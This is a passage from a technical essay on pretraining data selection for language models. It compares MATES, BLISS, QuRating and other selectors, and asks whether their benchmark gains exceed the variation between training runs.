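| Pythia, 2.8B | BLISS | 45.2 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| LLaMA, 0.5B | MATES | 43.12 | 44.53 | 45.01 |
| LLaMA, 0.5B | BLISS | 43.12 | 44.57 | 45.65 |

BLISS's largest lead over MATES is 1.4 points, at the end of training with 2.8 billion parameters. But the two Pythia models already differed by 0.7 points after the first round, before either method was used to select data. MATES was ahead at that point, so BLISS had to make up the difference, but the gap also means that something other than selection can move the average by half the final lead.

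For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Hao and colleagues reused the text selected in the one-billion-parameter experiment. This is a useful test of whether selected data carries over to a larger model, which would save compute because the selection wouldn't have to be repeated. It is a less fair test of MATES, whose main idea is to measure what helps the particular model being trained. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was also trained on only about five tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for the one-billion-parameter model, so the result describes an early stage of its training.

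The LLaMA comparison is cleaner because both selectors had the same score after the random round. They were still tied after one round of selection, and BLISS led by 0.6 points after the second. However, Hao and colleagues changed BLISS for this run. They first trained the proxy model for 240 steps to imitate the target model's predictions, then removed the KL term and reset the proxy to that state after every 50 updates of the score model. The result therefore supports a variant of BLISS that they did not test on the Pythia models.

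Neither experiment includes a model that continued training on random text after the first round. The results therefore show which selector did better, but not how much of the improvement in rounds two and three came from selection rather than longer training.

### What "1.7 times faster" and "half the FLOPs" measure

In their conference slides, Yu and colleagues report that MATES reaches the final accuracy of random selection with less than half of the FLOPs. At one billion parameters, it needs 43.3% of the FLOPs, including those used for selection, which they also express as "2.3x Faster". Hao and colleagues compare BLISS with MATES instead of random selection, and report that BLISS reaches the performance of MATES 1.7 times as fast.

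Such a number is the baseline's total compute divided by the compute the other method had used when its curve first reached the baseline's final score. MATES reached that point at 43.3% of the random run's compute, which is about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or roughly step 20,000 of 50,000. By then the model had completed one stage of training on selected text. The remaining 30,000 steps raised its average from about 46.4 to 47.5.

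Accuracy rises so slowly in this part of training that a small lead corresponds to a large saving. Suppose that every doubling of compute adds b points. A lead of g points is then worth a speed-up of

2^(g/b)

A lead of 0.4 points is equivalent to a speed-up of only 1.07 times if doubling the amount of training adds 4 points, 1.3 times if it adds 1 point, and 1.7 times if it adds half a point. These models are near the low end of that range, where a doubling adds little. Yu and colleagues plot the one-billion-parameter curves for MATES and random selection on an axis that runs only from 44% to 48%, and they report that MATES does as well as, or better than, training on three times as much data.

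BLISS's figures imply an even flatter curve. If it reached MATES's final 47.5 with 1/1.7, or 59%, of the compute, the other 41% added 0.4 points, which is about half a point per doubling. On a curve this flat, small errors in accuracy change the speed-up a lot. Shifting all of BLISS's scores by 0.2 points would change the speed-up from 1.7 to 1.3 if they were lowered, or to 2.2 if they were raised. The average for MATES at 410 million parameters changed by about 0.2 points when Hao and colleagues retested it.

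The uncertainty is greater because Hao and colleagues evaluated the model only once every 10,000 steps, which gives the curve just five points. A ratio of 1.7 would result if BLISS first matched MATES's final score at the third test (50,000 / 30,000 ≈ 1.67). Matching it at the second test would have given 2.5, and at the fourth, 1.25.

The speed-ups of 2.3 and 1.7 can't be multiplied to show that BLISS is four times as fast as random selection, because the first applies at an accuracy of 46.4% and the second at 47.5%, which the random model never reached. Neither is comparable with QuRating's speed-up of 1.5, which means that its best model matched one trained on 50% more randomly selected text. That figure counts only training tokens and leaves out the compute for the ratings.

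## Are the differences larger than the variation between training runs?

MATES's gain over random selection is probably larger than the variation between training runs, but BLISS's lead over MATES may not be. The MATES and BLISS papers each use one training run per method at each model size, so neither shows directly how much the nine-task average would change if someone ran the same recipe again.

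Repeating an experiment could give different scores for several reasons. Each benchmark has a limited number of questions, and another equally suitable set would give a slightly different score (item sampling error). Training starts from random parameters and processes documents in a random order, so the same recipe produces a somewhat different model each time, with different scores (seed variance). Selectors also make random choices, so rerunning the selection would give the target model different text.

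### What the numbers in brackets measure

Both papers print a standard error beside every score. For example, the 410-million-parameter model trained on random text has a SciQ score of 64.1 (1.5). Both groups tested their models with lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program, and Hao and colleagues write that the errors come from it as well. The program needs only the share of correct answers, p, and the number of questions, n:

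standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

SciQ has 1,000 questions, so the standard error is √(0.641 × 0.359 / 1,000), or 1.5 points. The same formula gives the reported standard error for all nine tasks.

| Task | Questions | Score, random selection, 410M | Calculated error | Printed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 1,000 | 64.1 | 1.52 | 1.5 |
| ARC-E | 2,376 | 40.2 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| ARC-C | 1,172 | 25.6 | 1.28 | 1.3 |
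| LogiQA | 651 | 24.7 | 1.69 | 1.7 |
| OBQA | 500 | 29.4 | 2.04 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 58.9 | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 39.7 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 67.1 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 50.6 | 1.41 | 1.4 |

The printed errors are therefore item sampling errors. They can be calculated from a single trained model, so they don't measure variation between seeds. BLISS reports no repeated training runs, even in its 2026 conference version. QuRating and MATES report none either, although MATES describes its gains as significant.

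The error reported for the nine-task average is 1.3 or 1.4, about the same as for a typical single task. The average should have a much smaller error, because chance errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the tasks are independent, its error is the square root of the sum of the nine squared errors, divided by nine. That comes to √16.1 / 9, or about 0.45. The difference between two models that each have this error would then have an error of about 0.64.

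| Comparison | Gap, 410M | Gap ÷ error | Gap, 1B | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATES over random | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| QuRating over random | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| MATES over QuRating | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| BLISS over MATES | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Researchers usually call a difference real only if it is at least about two standard errors. MATES's gain over random selection is close to that threshold at both sizes, and BLISS's lead over MATES is far below it. A reader who took the printed standard error of 1.4 at face value would get an error of about 2.0 for each difference and conclude that no selector had beaten random selection. The papers overstate the item sampling error of the average about threefold and leave out seed variance.

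The nine-task average also uses the questions inefficiently, because it gives small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. OBQA and LogiQA have about 5% of the questions but contribute over 40% of the item sampling variance, while HellaSwag has 45% of the questions and contributes under 2%. At one billion parameters, BLISS leads MATES on HellaSwag by 2.5 points, 3.5 times the error of that difference. If every question counted equally, BLISS's overall lead at that size would be 1.2 points instead of 0.4. Choosing this weighting after seeing the results would bias the comparison against MATES, but the HellaSwag gap is too large for the choice of questions to explain.

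### Why a paired test would be sharper

The error of 0.64 is calculated as if the two models answered separate sets of questions, but they answered the same ones. A question that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other, and only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between them.

Suppose two models each answer about 60% of 1,000 questions correctly. Only the first is right on 80 questions and only the second on 70, so the first leads by 1 point. Treating the scores as independent gives this lead a standard error of 2.2 points. Pairing them by question reduces it to 1.2, because the models are both right or both wrong on the other 850 questions.

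Pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers. At one billion parameters, MATES's 1.1-point gain over random selection would reach two standard errors if r were about 0.25, which seems likely for two models of the same size. BLISS's 0.4-point lead over MATES would reach that threshold only if r were about 0.9. A correlation that high seems unlikely for models trained on different text, especially on tasks where both score close to chance.

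Hao and colleagues could have run this paired test at 410 million parameters, since they had both their own model and the one Yu and colleagues had published. But even a perfect paired test would only show that one saved model is better than another. Showing that a method is better also requires knowing how much its models vary between training runs.

### How much do scores vary between runs?

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured training noise using 10 runs with different seeds. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used 20 models of one billion parameters, 10 trained with different initial parameters and 10 with the documents in different orders. It also recorded how much each score moved between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during a run.

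The benchmarks whose scores moved most between the last checkpoints (checkpoint noise) also varied most between runs. Checkpoint noise explained 82% of the differences between benchmarks in initialisation noise and 86% of those in data-order noise. Anyone with a single run can therefore measure checkpoint noise to see which benchmarks to distrust. But the two kinds of noise can be highly correlated and still differ in size, so checkpoint noise can't replace seed variance in an error calculation.

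On ARC-C, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. Thirty independent draws from a bell curve usually span about four standard deviations, so the standard deviation was probably about 0.4 points. If all nine tasks varied independently by that much, the standard deviation of their average would be only 0.14 points. The true figure is likely higher, because a run that does well on one task may also do well on others, and because some tasks are noisier than ARC-C. The one-billion-parameter model also trained for about four times as many tokens as the models in the MATES and BLISS comparison.

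BoolQ is one of the noisier tasks. Heineman and colleagues cite it as a benchmark with little item sampling error but a lot of checkpoint noise. This is probably because every question has a yes or no answer, so a small change in a model's tendency to answer yes can change hundreds of answers at once. The item sampling formula assumes that chance affects each question separately, so it doesn't capture these shared changes. About 62% of the answers are yes, so always answering yes would score higher than every model in the main comparison. A five-point swing on BoolQ moves the nine-task average by more than half a point, which helps explain why leaving BoolQ out shrank several of BLISS's ablation results.

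In the same work, Heineman and colleagues directly tested whether benchmarks can distinguish training corpora. They used 25 one-billion-parameter models from the DataDecide project, each trained on a different corpus. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and worst models' scores by the standard deviation of the checkpoint noise.

| Benchmark | Ratio, accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte |
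|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 21.0 | 64.6 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| ARC-C | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 |

Twenty-five equally good models would produce a ratio of about 3.9 through noise alone, so accuracy on PIQA barely separates the corpora. It still gives some information, since rankings of much smaller models agreed with these rankings on 73% of pairs. But the 25 corpora include very different collections of text, whereas MATES and BLISS both choose from C4 with the same reference set, so the true difference between them is probably smaller and harder to detect.

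Bits per byte is the negative base-two logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It improves gradually as that probability rises, whereas accuracy changes only when the answer the model ranks first changes. The number of runs needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the ratio in the table, so switching from accuracy to bits per byte could reduce the runs needed on ARC-C by a factor of about 46. On HellaSwag, the factor is only 1.6. However, bits per byte ignores the wrong options, so it can improve while the model still ranks a wrong answer first.

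Averaging a model's last few checkpoints also removes some of the noise. When models were scored in bits per byte on the average of 30 tasks, this raised the share of pairs that the smallest models ranked in the same order as the largest from 68.9% to 71.3%. For stability, Yu and colleagues trained the model for 200 more steps before each test, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its usual value. That reduces the noise within a run, but can't remove the differences between runs.

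Even those 200 steps can shift a single task's score by several points. When Yu and colleagues changed only the text used in them, the 410-million-parameter model's SciQ score with two worked examples was 76.7 for MATES's predictions, 72.7 for DsDm and 70.4 for measured influence. MATES's predictions approximate the measured influence, so their six-point lead over it seems more likely to come from an unstable score than from better selection.

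### What happens if the selector draws again?

MATES samples its training text, so two draws from the same scores would contain different documents. If its predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, two draws of 20% at temperature 1 would share only about 28% of their documents, compared with 20% for two completely random draws. But replacing most of the documents may not change the model much, because the new ones come from the same distribution and there are millions of them.

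BLISS keeps the highest-scoring documents, so randomness enters earlier, through the starting parameters of its proxy and score models and the sample of text they train on. Changing either could alter the ranking of whole groups of similar documents, which might affect the target model more than redrawing individual documents would.

Neither paper measures the variation between training runs. Training several target models on the same selected subset would give the seed variance, and repeating the whole procedure, including selection, would give the total variance. A comparison of methods needs the total variance, because anyone who adopts BLISS will have to run the selection again.

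### Accidental repeats

In BLISS's experiment with 2.8-billion-parameter models, the MATES and BLISS models both trained on random text in the first round, which makes them close to two runs of the same recipe. They scored 45.9 and 45.2 after that round. A gap of 0.7 points between two such runs suggests a standard deviation of 0.7/√2, or about 0.5, but one pair gives only a very rough estimate. A gap at least this large would occur about one time in three if the standard deviation were 0.5, and about one time in ten if it were 0.3.

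The two runs may also have differed in more than their seeds. Hao and colleagues might have used separate training programs with slightly different settings for the two methods. The random text may have come from different parts of C4, since BLISS draws each round's data from a different fifth of the corpus. Both models had been trained on only about five billion tokens, and scores may be less stable that early in training.

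The LLaMA experiment doesn't provide a second estimate of the variation between training runs. Both selectors have the same first-round score and standard error, so Hao and colleagues probably trained one starting model and then continued training it separately with each selector.

The QuRating experiments give another rough estimate. Wettig and colleagues trained three models on the same text in different orders, and the models averaged 44.9, 45.5 and 45.4. If sorting by difficulty doesn't itself affect the scores, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.3. The standard deviation was only about 0.15 across their random-selection model and the four models trained with reversed ratings at temperature 2, even though each was trained on different text.

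It is therefore reasonable to assume that a benchmark average has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points between training runs, though it could be lower. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.42 to 0.71 points. QuRating's 1.8-point gain on its own corpus is large compared with either figure. MATES's gains over random selection average 1.2 points across its two model sizes, which is 4 standard errors if the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 and 2.4 if it is 0.5. BLISS's 0.4-point lead over MATES is less than one standard error in both cases.

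### How many runs would it take?

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two methods, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the number of runs per method is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

| True difference | Example | Runs per method, σ = 0.3 | Runs per method, σ = 0.5 |
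|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | BLISS over MATES, 410M | 36 | 99 |
| 0.4 | BLISS over MATES, 1B | 9 | 25 |
| 0.6 | MATES over QuRating | 4 | 11 |
| 1.1 | MATES over random, 1B | 2 | 4 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, because the researchers would also have to estimate σ from those runs. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, so comparing the two best selectors with each other takes far more runs than comparing either with random selection.

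More training runs do not remove item sampling error, because every run is tested on the same questions. With enough runs, researchers could be certain that BLISS beats MATES on these 22,000 questions but still be unsure whether it would beat MATES on a new set.

### The case for single runs

The strongest practical reason for training each model only once is the compute that repeated runs need. Yu and colleagues report four days per run at one billion parameters. At that rate, nine runs each of BLISS and MATES would occupy a machine with eight A6000 processors for 72 days, and repeating the selection for every run would add about 16 days in total. Twenty-five runs each would take 200 days, plus about 44 for selection. That is a lot for a university laboratory. But three runs each of MATES and random selection would take only 24 days of pretraining, and would be about enough to confirm a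 gain of 1.1 points.

BLISS and MATES are each scored after every round, but these scores can't substitute for repeated training runs because they aren't independent. The model in round three is the round-two model with more training, so a run that is ahead early by chance can stay ahead for the rest of training. This also applies to the 2.8-billion-parameter experiment, where BLISS is ahead after both rounds of selection.

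Agreement across model sizes is better evidence for BLISS than any one of its smaller leads, because the target models are separate. BLISS finished ahead of MATES in all four experiments, by 0.2, 0.4, 1.4 and 0.6 points. If the methods were equally good, BLISS would win all four about one time in sixteen. The average lead is 0.66 points, which is 3.1 standard errors if the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points and 1.9 if it is 0.5.

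That calculation treats the four experiments as independent, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on text selected in the one-billion-parameter experiment, so a lucky selection would have improved both results. The 2.8-billion-parameter result also accounts for more than half of the total lead. Without it, the average falls to 0.41 points, or between 1.0 and 1.7 standard errors. Results on individual benchmarks are also less consistent across model sizes. BLISS leads on HellaSwag by 2.5 points at one billion parameters but by only 0.2 points at 410 million.

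When Yu and colleagues varied how often MATES updated its scorer, the average scores stayed within 0.2 points of one another, which they call "little fluctuations". These runs shared their first 40,000 steps, so they reveal little about the effect of a new initialisation. Larger changes on individual tasks also cancelled out in the average. LogiQA, for instance, ranged from 25.3 to 27.6. Yet 0.2 points is also the lead over MATES that Hao and colleagues count as an improvement at the same model size.

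The consistency of the gains over random selection across tasks is evidence that they are real. MATES beats random selection on all nine tasks at one billion parameters and on eight at 410 million. If each task were an independent coin toss, nine wins out of nine would happen once in 512 tries. BLISS beats MATES on six of nine tasks at one billion parameters, and six or more wins would happen by luck about a quarter of the time. The tasks are not fully independent, because one bad random-selection run could lose on many of them at once.

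Every selector is compared with the same random-selection run. If that one-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 points too low by chance, the gains of QuRating, MATES, BLISS and SemDeDup are all 0.3 points too high, and agreement among them wouldn't reveal the error. The baseline is therefore the most useful model to retrain. Repeating it many times would reduce the seed error in every comparison with it by up to 30%, even with only one run per selector, and would directly measure how much the nine-task average varies between runs.

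## Do the gains hold with other corpora, larger models and stronger baselines?

Learned selectors usually beat random selection on other corpora, but their ranking changes. On SlimPajama, QuRating gained more than two points over random selection and MATES gained nothing, whereas MATES did better than QuRating on C4. None of the comparisons below includes a run of BLISS, so the only evidence for it still comes from Hao and colleagues.

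### How much is left to gain on C4?

The C4 comparison is a narrow test. C4's hand-written rules have already removed much of the worst text, which leaves less for a selector to filter out. The models are small, and a fifth of C4 is about 44 billion tokens, so a 25-billion-token training run doesn't need to repeat any of the selected text. Random selection is also a weak baseline, because developers can download a quality classifier instead.

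*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar et al., 2025) compared the gains from selection on three corpora that had been filtered to different degrees. Its method, developed at Google DeepMind, closely resembles BLISS. A 50-million-parameter scorer weights the documents in each batch, an inner language model trains on the weighted batch, and the scorer learns to lower that model's loss on held-out text, which comes from the corpus itself instead of LAMBADA. DataRater also differentiates directly through the inner model's last two training steps, so it needs no approximate inverse Hessian. Two steps worked about as well as larger numbers, up to the maximum of eight tested. This is mild evidence that looking further ahead doesn't improve selection, although eight steps is still a short horizon.

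DataRater trained one rater for each corpus and used it to filter text for models of 50 million to one billion parameters. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores.

| Corpus | Best share to discard | Average gain, four model sizes | 1B model, unfiltered text | 1B model, filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 1.8 | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| C4 before cleaning | 50% | 1.4 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
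| C4 | 10% | 0.5 | 48.1 | 48.9 |

On average, the gain is smallest on C4. C4's hand-written cleaning rules also raised scores far more than DataRater, the learned selector. At one billion parameters, the model trained on C4 scored about six points higher than the one trained on the uncleaned version, and DataRater recovered only half a point of that gap. One reason may be that DataRater's target was the uncleaned text, including menus and error messages, so its training did little to reward choosing clean prose.

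DataRater did best on C4 when it discarded only a tenth of the text, whereas MATES and BLISS discard four fifths. The difference probably comes from their reference sets. Strict selection moves the training text away from C4 as a whole. This hurts DataRater's objective but can help a selector tuned to a single benchmark.

### QuRating and MATES on SlimPajama

In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran both QuRating and MATES on SlimPajama. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens with fixed domain proportions, much as Wettig and colleagues had done. The scores are averages over eight tasks.

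| Selection | Average | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.8 | |
| Random, twice as many tokens | 45.7 | 1.9 |
| MATES | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 45.8 | 2.0 |
| QuRating, writing style | 45.8 | 2.1 |
| QuRating, educational value | 46.2 | 2.4 |
| Meta-rater | 47.0 | 3.2 |

QuRating's 2.4-point lead over MATES is too large to attribute to the random seed. Even if the standard deviation between runs were 0.5 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the lead is more than three times that.

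However, the version of MATES in this experiment may be weaker than the original. Zhuang and colleagues kept the documents with the highest predicted influence instead of sampling at a temperature of 1, and they appear to have selected data only once. Both changes lowered the scores in Yu and colleagues' tests of MATES. The corpus also suits QuRating, whose rater was trained on SlimPajama documents.

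The random-selection model may have scored low by chance. Selecting for writing style gained 2.1 points here, but only 0.1 in Wettig and colleagues' experiment with the same corpus, model size and token budget. Zhuang and colleagues cite that earlier result as agreeing with their own analysis, even though their benchmark results contradict it. A low baseline would inflate every gain in the table but would not change the order of QuRating and MATES.

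QuRating's advantage also depends on the task. Selecting for educational value raised general knowledge scores by 4.9 points but lowered reading comprehension scores by 1.9. MATES raised reading comprehension scores by 0.5 points.

Meta-rater combines 25 scores, including QuRating's four. It trains 256 language models of 18 million parameters, each on text selected with a different random weighting of the scores, and records their validation losses. It then fits a regression model to predict the loss from the weighting, and selects data using the weightings with the lowest predicted loss. This search takes under 1% of the compute for pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but producing the 25 scores takes 1.4 times as much as pretraining. For a single model, a fairer baseline would therefore use the same total compute to train on about 73 billion tokens of random text, more than the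 60 billion that Zhuang and colleagues tried.

### How strong are the simple classifiers?

Two public classifiers are stronger baselines than random selection. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is a small model trained to predict a large language model's grades for educational value, so its signal is similar to QuRating's. DataComp-LM's fastText classifier uses only the words in a document and is trained to favour text that resembles instruction-tuning data (example requests with good answers).

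On SlimPajama, QuRating's educational-value rating beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier by only 0.4 points, which could easily be noise. Zhuang and colleagues count 6.18 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for scoring the corpus with QuRating's four ratings and 0.44 × 10¹⁹ for scoring it with FineWeb-Edu's one.

MATES did better in the DataComp-LM setting, where Yu and colleagues used it as a baseline for Group-MATES. The pool there had already passed the fastText filter, so the score for random selection is in effect the filter's own score. MATES beat random selection by 0.9 points with 412 million parameters and by 0.8 with 1.4 billion. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gained 0.5 points at the smaller size and lost 0.2 at the larger. At the larger size, its reading comprehension score was 14.7, against 22.1 for random selection, and its world knowledge score was 33.6, against 30.8. Yu and colleagues did not test QuRating.

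The next table collects the gains over random selection. The benchmarks and scales differ between experiments, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Corpus and target model | QuRating | MATES | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, 1B | 0.5 | 1.1 | |
| SlimPajama, 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| DataComp-LM, 1.4B | | 0.8 | −0.2 |

MATES does better than competing methods in its designers' experiments but worse in those run by other researchers. The designers may have known better how to set it up, or they may have chosen corpora and benchmarks that suit it. Running the original MATES code on SlimPajama would help to distinguish these explanations.

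### PreSelect and the neuron-activated graph

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, compared both classifiers with a new method, PreSelect, which favours documents on which better language models have lower loss. They ranked six Llama models by their average score on 12 benchmarks and measured each model's loss on 900,000 documents. A document's predictive strength is the share of model pairs in which the model with the higher benchmark score also has the lower loss. Six models make 15 pairs, so a document that meets this condition for 12 pairs scores 0.8. They then trained a fastText classifier to separate high-scoring documents from low-scoring ones and used it to score the rest of the corpus.

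All the methods kept 10% of a web corpus that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated. The figures are Shum and colleagues' averages for a set of representative tasks.

| Target model and tokens | Random | FineWeb-Edu | DataComp-LM fastText | PreSelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M, 8 billion | 24.2 | | 25.7 | 27.0 |
| 1B, 30 billion | 28.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 33.4 |
| 3B, 100 billion | 34.7 | | 37.8 | 39.5 |

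A one-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion random tokens scored 31.3, so on these tasks, selecting data with either public classifier helped about as much as training on ten times as much random text. A new selector can therefore clearly beat random selection and still do worse than a free word-based filter. However, PreSelect's lead over random selection at one billion parameters is 5.3 points on the representative tasks but only 3.1 on the full set of 15 benchmarks.

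Shum and colleagues also tested PreSelect on C4 in the MATES paper's setting, and took the other methods' scores from that paper. On eight tasks (the usual nine without BoolQ), the one-billion-parameter models averaged 44.7 with random selection, 45.2 with QuRating, 45.8 with MATES and 46.8 with PreSelect. BLISS's published scores on the same eight tasks average 46.4, so PreSelect would rank first and BLISS second. PreSelect's lead comes from ARC-E, where it scored 50.4 against 45.7 for BLISS. BLISS was about three points ahead on both HellaSwag and PIQA. PreSelect also relies much more on outside resources, since its signal depends on benchmark results and on pretrained models of up to 65 billion parameters.

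*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) selects documents by comparing neuron activations in an existing model. The method finds the 0.3% of neurons in each layer that respond most strongly to each document, then ranks documents by how much these neurons overlap with those that respond to examples from a target benchmark. The experiments compare it with random selection, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and BETR, which uses embedding similarity, but not with QuRating, MATES or BLISS.

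With 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens, random selection averaged 44.9 over six benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu 47.4, BETR 48.8 and the neuron method 49.8. But the last two averages each come from six separate models, each trained on text chosen for the one benchmark it was tested on. When a single model was trained for all six benchmarks, the neuron method averaged between 47.6 and 48.5, depending on which existing model supplied the neurons, and BETR fell to 44.4. A fair comparison therefore puts the neuron method 0.2 to 1.1 points ahead of FineWeb-Edu. Five repeated runs of the random baseline had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points on individual benchmarks, so a 1.1-point lead is probably a real improvement, but a 0.2-point lead may not be.

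### Do the filters measure quality?

Classifiers of this kind may not detect quality at all. Shum and colleagues found that the words that most raise a document's score in DataComp-LM's fastText filter include "Why", "Answer:", "Question:" and "assistant.". Such a filter may favour a question-and-answer format, which most benchmarks use.

Corpora filtered for quality also don't produce the best scores on every benchmark. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained 3.36-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens from each of three corpora. C4 produced higher scores than both the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu corpora on HellaSwag and PIQA, but lower scores than at least one of them on each of the other six benchmarks shown. On all eight, the closer a corpus's word frequencies were to the benchmark's, the higher the score. C4's better results on HellaSwag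 and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, are hard to explain if the filters measure a general property of good text.

The filter does more than teach a question format, because it also helps on text without any questions. In Shum and colleagues' experiments, the fastText filter cut a one-billion-parameter model's error on raw mathematical text from 1.023 to 0.857 bits per character. Training on ten times as much random text lowered it only to 0.892. Results on raw code were similar. But the filter also selects more pages from mathematics and programming forums, so the improvement may reflect more mathematics and code in the training set rather than better writing about them. These classifiers are useful, but calling them "quality filters" seems to overstate what they do.

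### Can small runs choose data for larger ones?

Most developers test selection methods on small models and assume that the best method will also be best at full size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how often this assumption holds. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter and three seeds. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the better one at a small size was also better at one billion parameters, averaged over ten benchmarks and all three seeds.

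Comparing the results of 150-million-parameter models identified the better corpus for the larger model in about 80% of pairs, against 50% by chance, using about 2% of the larger model's compute. The figure would probably be lower for MATES and BLISS, because their selections from C4 should be much more alike than these 25 corpora. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results at several sizes and extrapolating them, but none gave better decisions for the same compute.

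Small runs can rank corpora wrongly for several reasons. Some corpora overtake others as models grow, which can't be seen from a ranking at one size. Scores also vary between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to two points on most tasks for some corpora. Benchmarks differ greatly in how much compute they need to rank corpora well. Very small models are enough on ARC-E, while HellaSwag scores are of little use until models pass a certain amount of compute. Predictions from BoolQ are clearly better than chance only when they use intermediate checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter models themselves. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy made several benchmarks, including HellaSwag and two coding tests, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute.

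Findings differ on how small a proxy model can be. Zhuang and colleagues enlarged Meta-rater's proxies from 18 to 46 million parameters, and 94.6% of the selected data stayed the same. Calian and colleagues found that inner-model size mattered more than any other setting, and that 400 million parameters worked better than 150 million. In BLISS, by contrast, the 31-million-parameter proxy did better than the one with 160 million. Perhaps the right size depends on the method, but the BLISS result comes from single runs.

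### Why the best strictness depends on compute

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. If a pool contains N tokens, the selector keeps a fraction f and the model trains on T tokens, then the model reads the selected text

T / (f × N)

times. Keeping 20% of C4 gives 0.57 readings in a 25-billion-token run, but 4.5 readings in a run of 200 billion tokens.

A model learns less from text each time it is repeated. Suppose that in a pool of 100 billion tokens, each billion of the best 10 billion yields 2 units of learning, each billion of the rest yields 1, and each repeat yields half as much as the previous reading. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

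| Training tokens | Best 10 billion only, repeated | Random text, read once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 20 | 11 |
| 20 billion | 30 | 22 |
| 40 billion | 37.5 | 44 |

The strict filter nearly doubles the value of a short run but does worse than no filter in a long one. At 40 billion tokens, training on the best text once and then on 30 billion tokens of ordinary text would be worth 50 billion, more than either the strict filter or no filter. Goyal, Maini and colleagues draw the same lesson in a 2024 paper subtitled "Data Curation Cannot Be Compute Agnostic", which Magnusson and colleagues cite.

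DataRater seems to contradict this, because the best share of data to discard stayed the same as models grew from 50 million to one billion parameters and training runs grew from about 1.3 to 25 billion tokens. But the pools were large enough that the runs probably never had to repeat text. Even with 75% of the Pile discarded, the longest run needed only about 100 billion candidate tokens. The result suggests that a larger model doesn't need a looser filter unless good text runs out.

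How much a model can repeat its training data without harm depends on how good the ranking is. The neuron-activated-graph experiments varied the share kept from a pool of 150 billion tokens, with HellaSwag as the target. Keeping 5% instead of 20% raised the score from 60.5 to 62.3, even though a 30-billion-token run would then need four passes over the selected text. With the same change, random selection lost 0.7 points and BETR lost 0.5, so four passes did little harm, and a good enough ranking more than made up for it.

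QuRating, MATES and BLISS all tuned or chose their filtering strictness for short training runs, so a developer training on several trillion tokens can't assume that keeping the top 20% of the data is still right.

### How large are the largest tests?

Among these works, Meta-rater reports the largest comparison of a learned selector with random selection on a broad set of tasks. A model with 3.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored 54.7 with Meta-rater's selection and 53.0 with random selection. With 7.2 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, the scores were 55.2 and 52.1. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the gain grows with scale, from 1.7 points to 3.1.

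The size of Meta-rater's gain at 7.2 billion parameters is doubtful because its baseline scored so low. The 7.2-billion-parameter model scored 0.9 points lower than the 3.3-billion-parameter model when both were trained on randomly selected text, even though the larger model had 50% more data. Something probably went wrong in that run, or the training settings didn't suit the larger model. If the larger baseline had matched the smaller one, Meta-rater's gain would be 2.3 points.

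Another test of the neuron-activated-graph selector used a seven-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens. The selector raised the HellaSwag score from 63.0 to 71.4, a gain of 8.4 points, which is close to its nine-point gain with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. However, the data was selected to target HellaSwag, and the test included no other benchmark.

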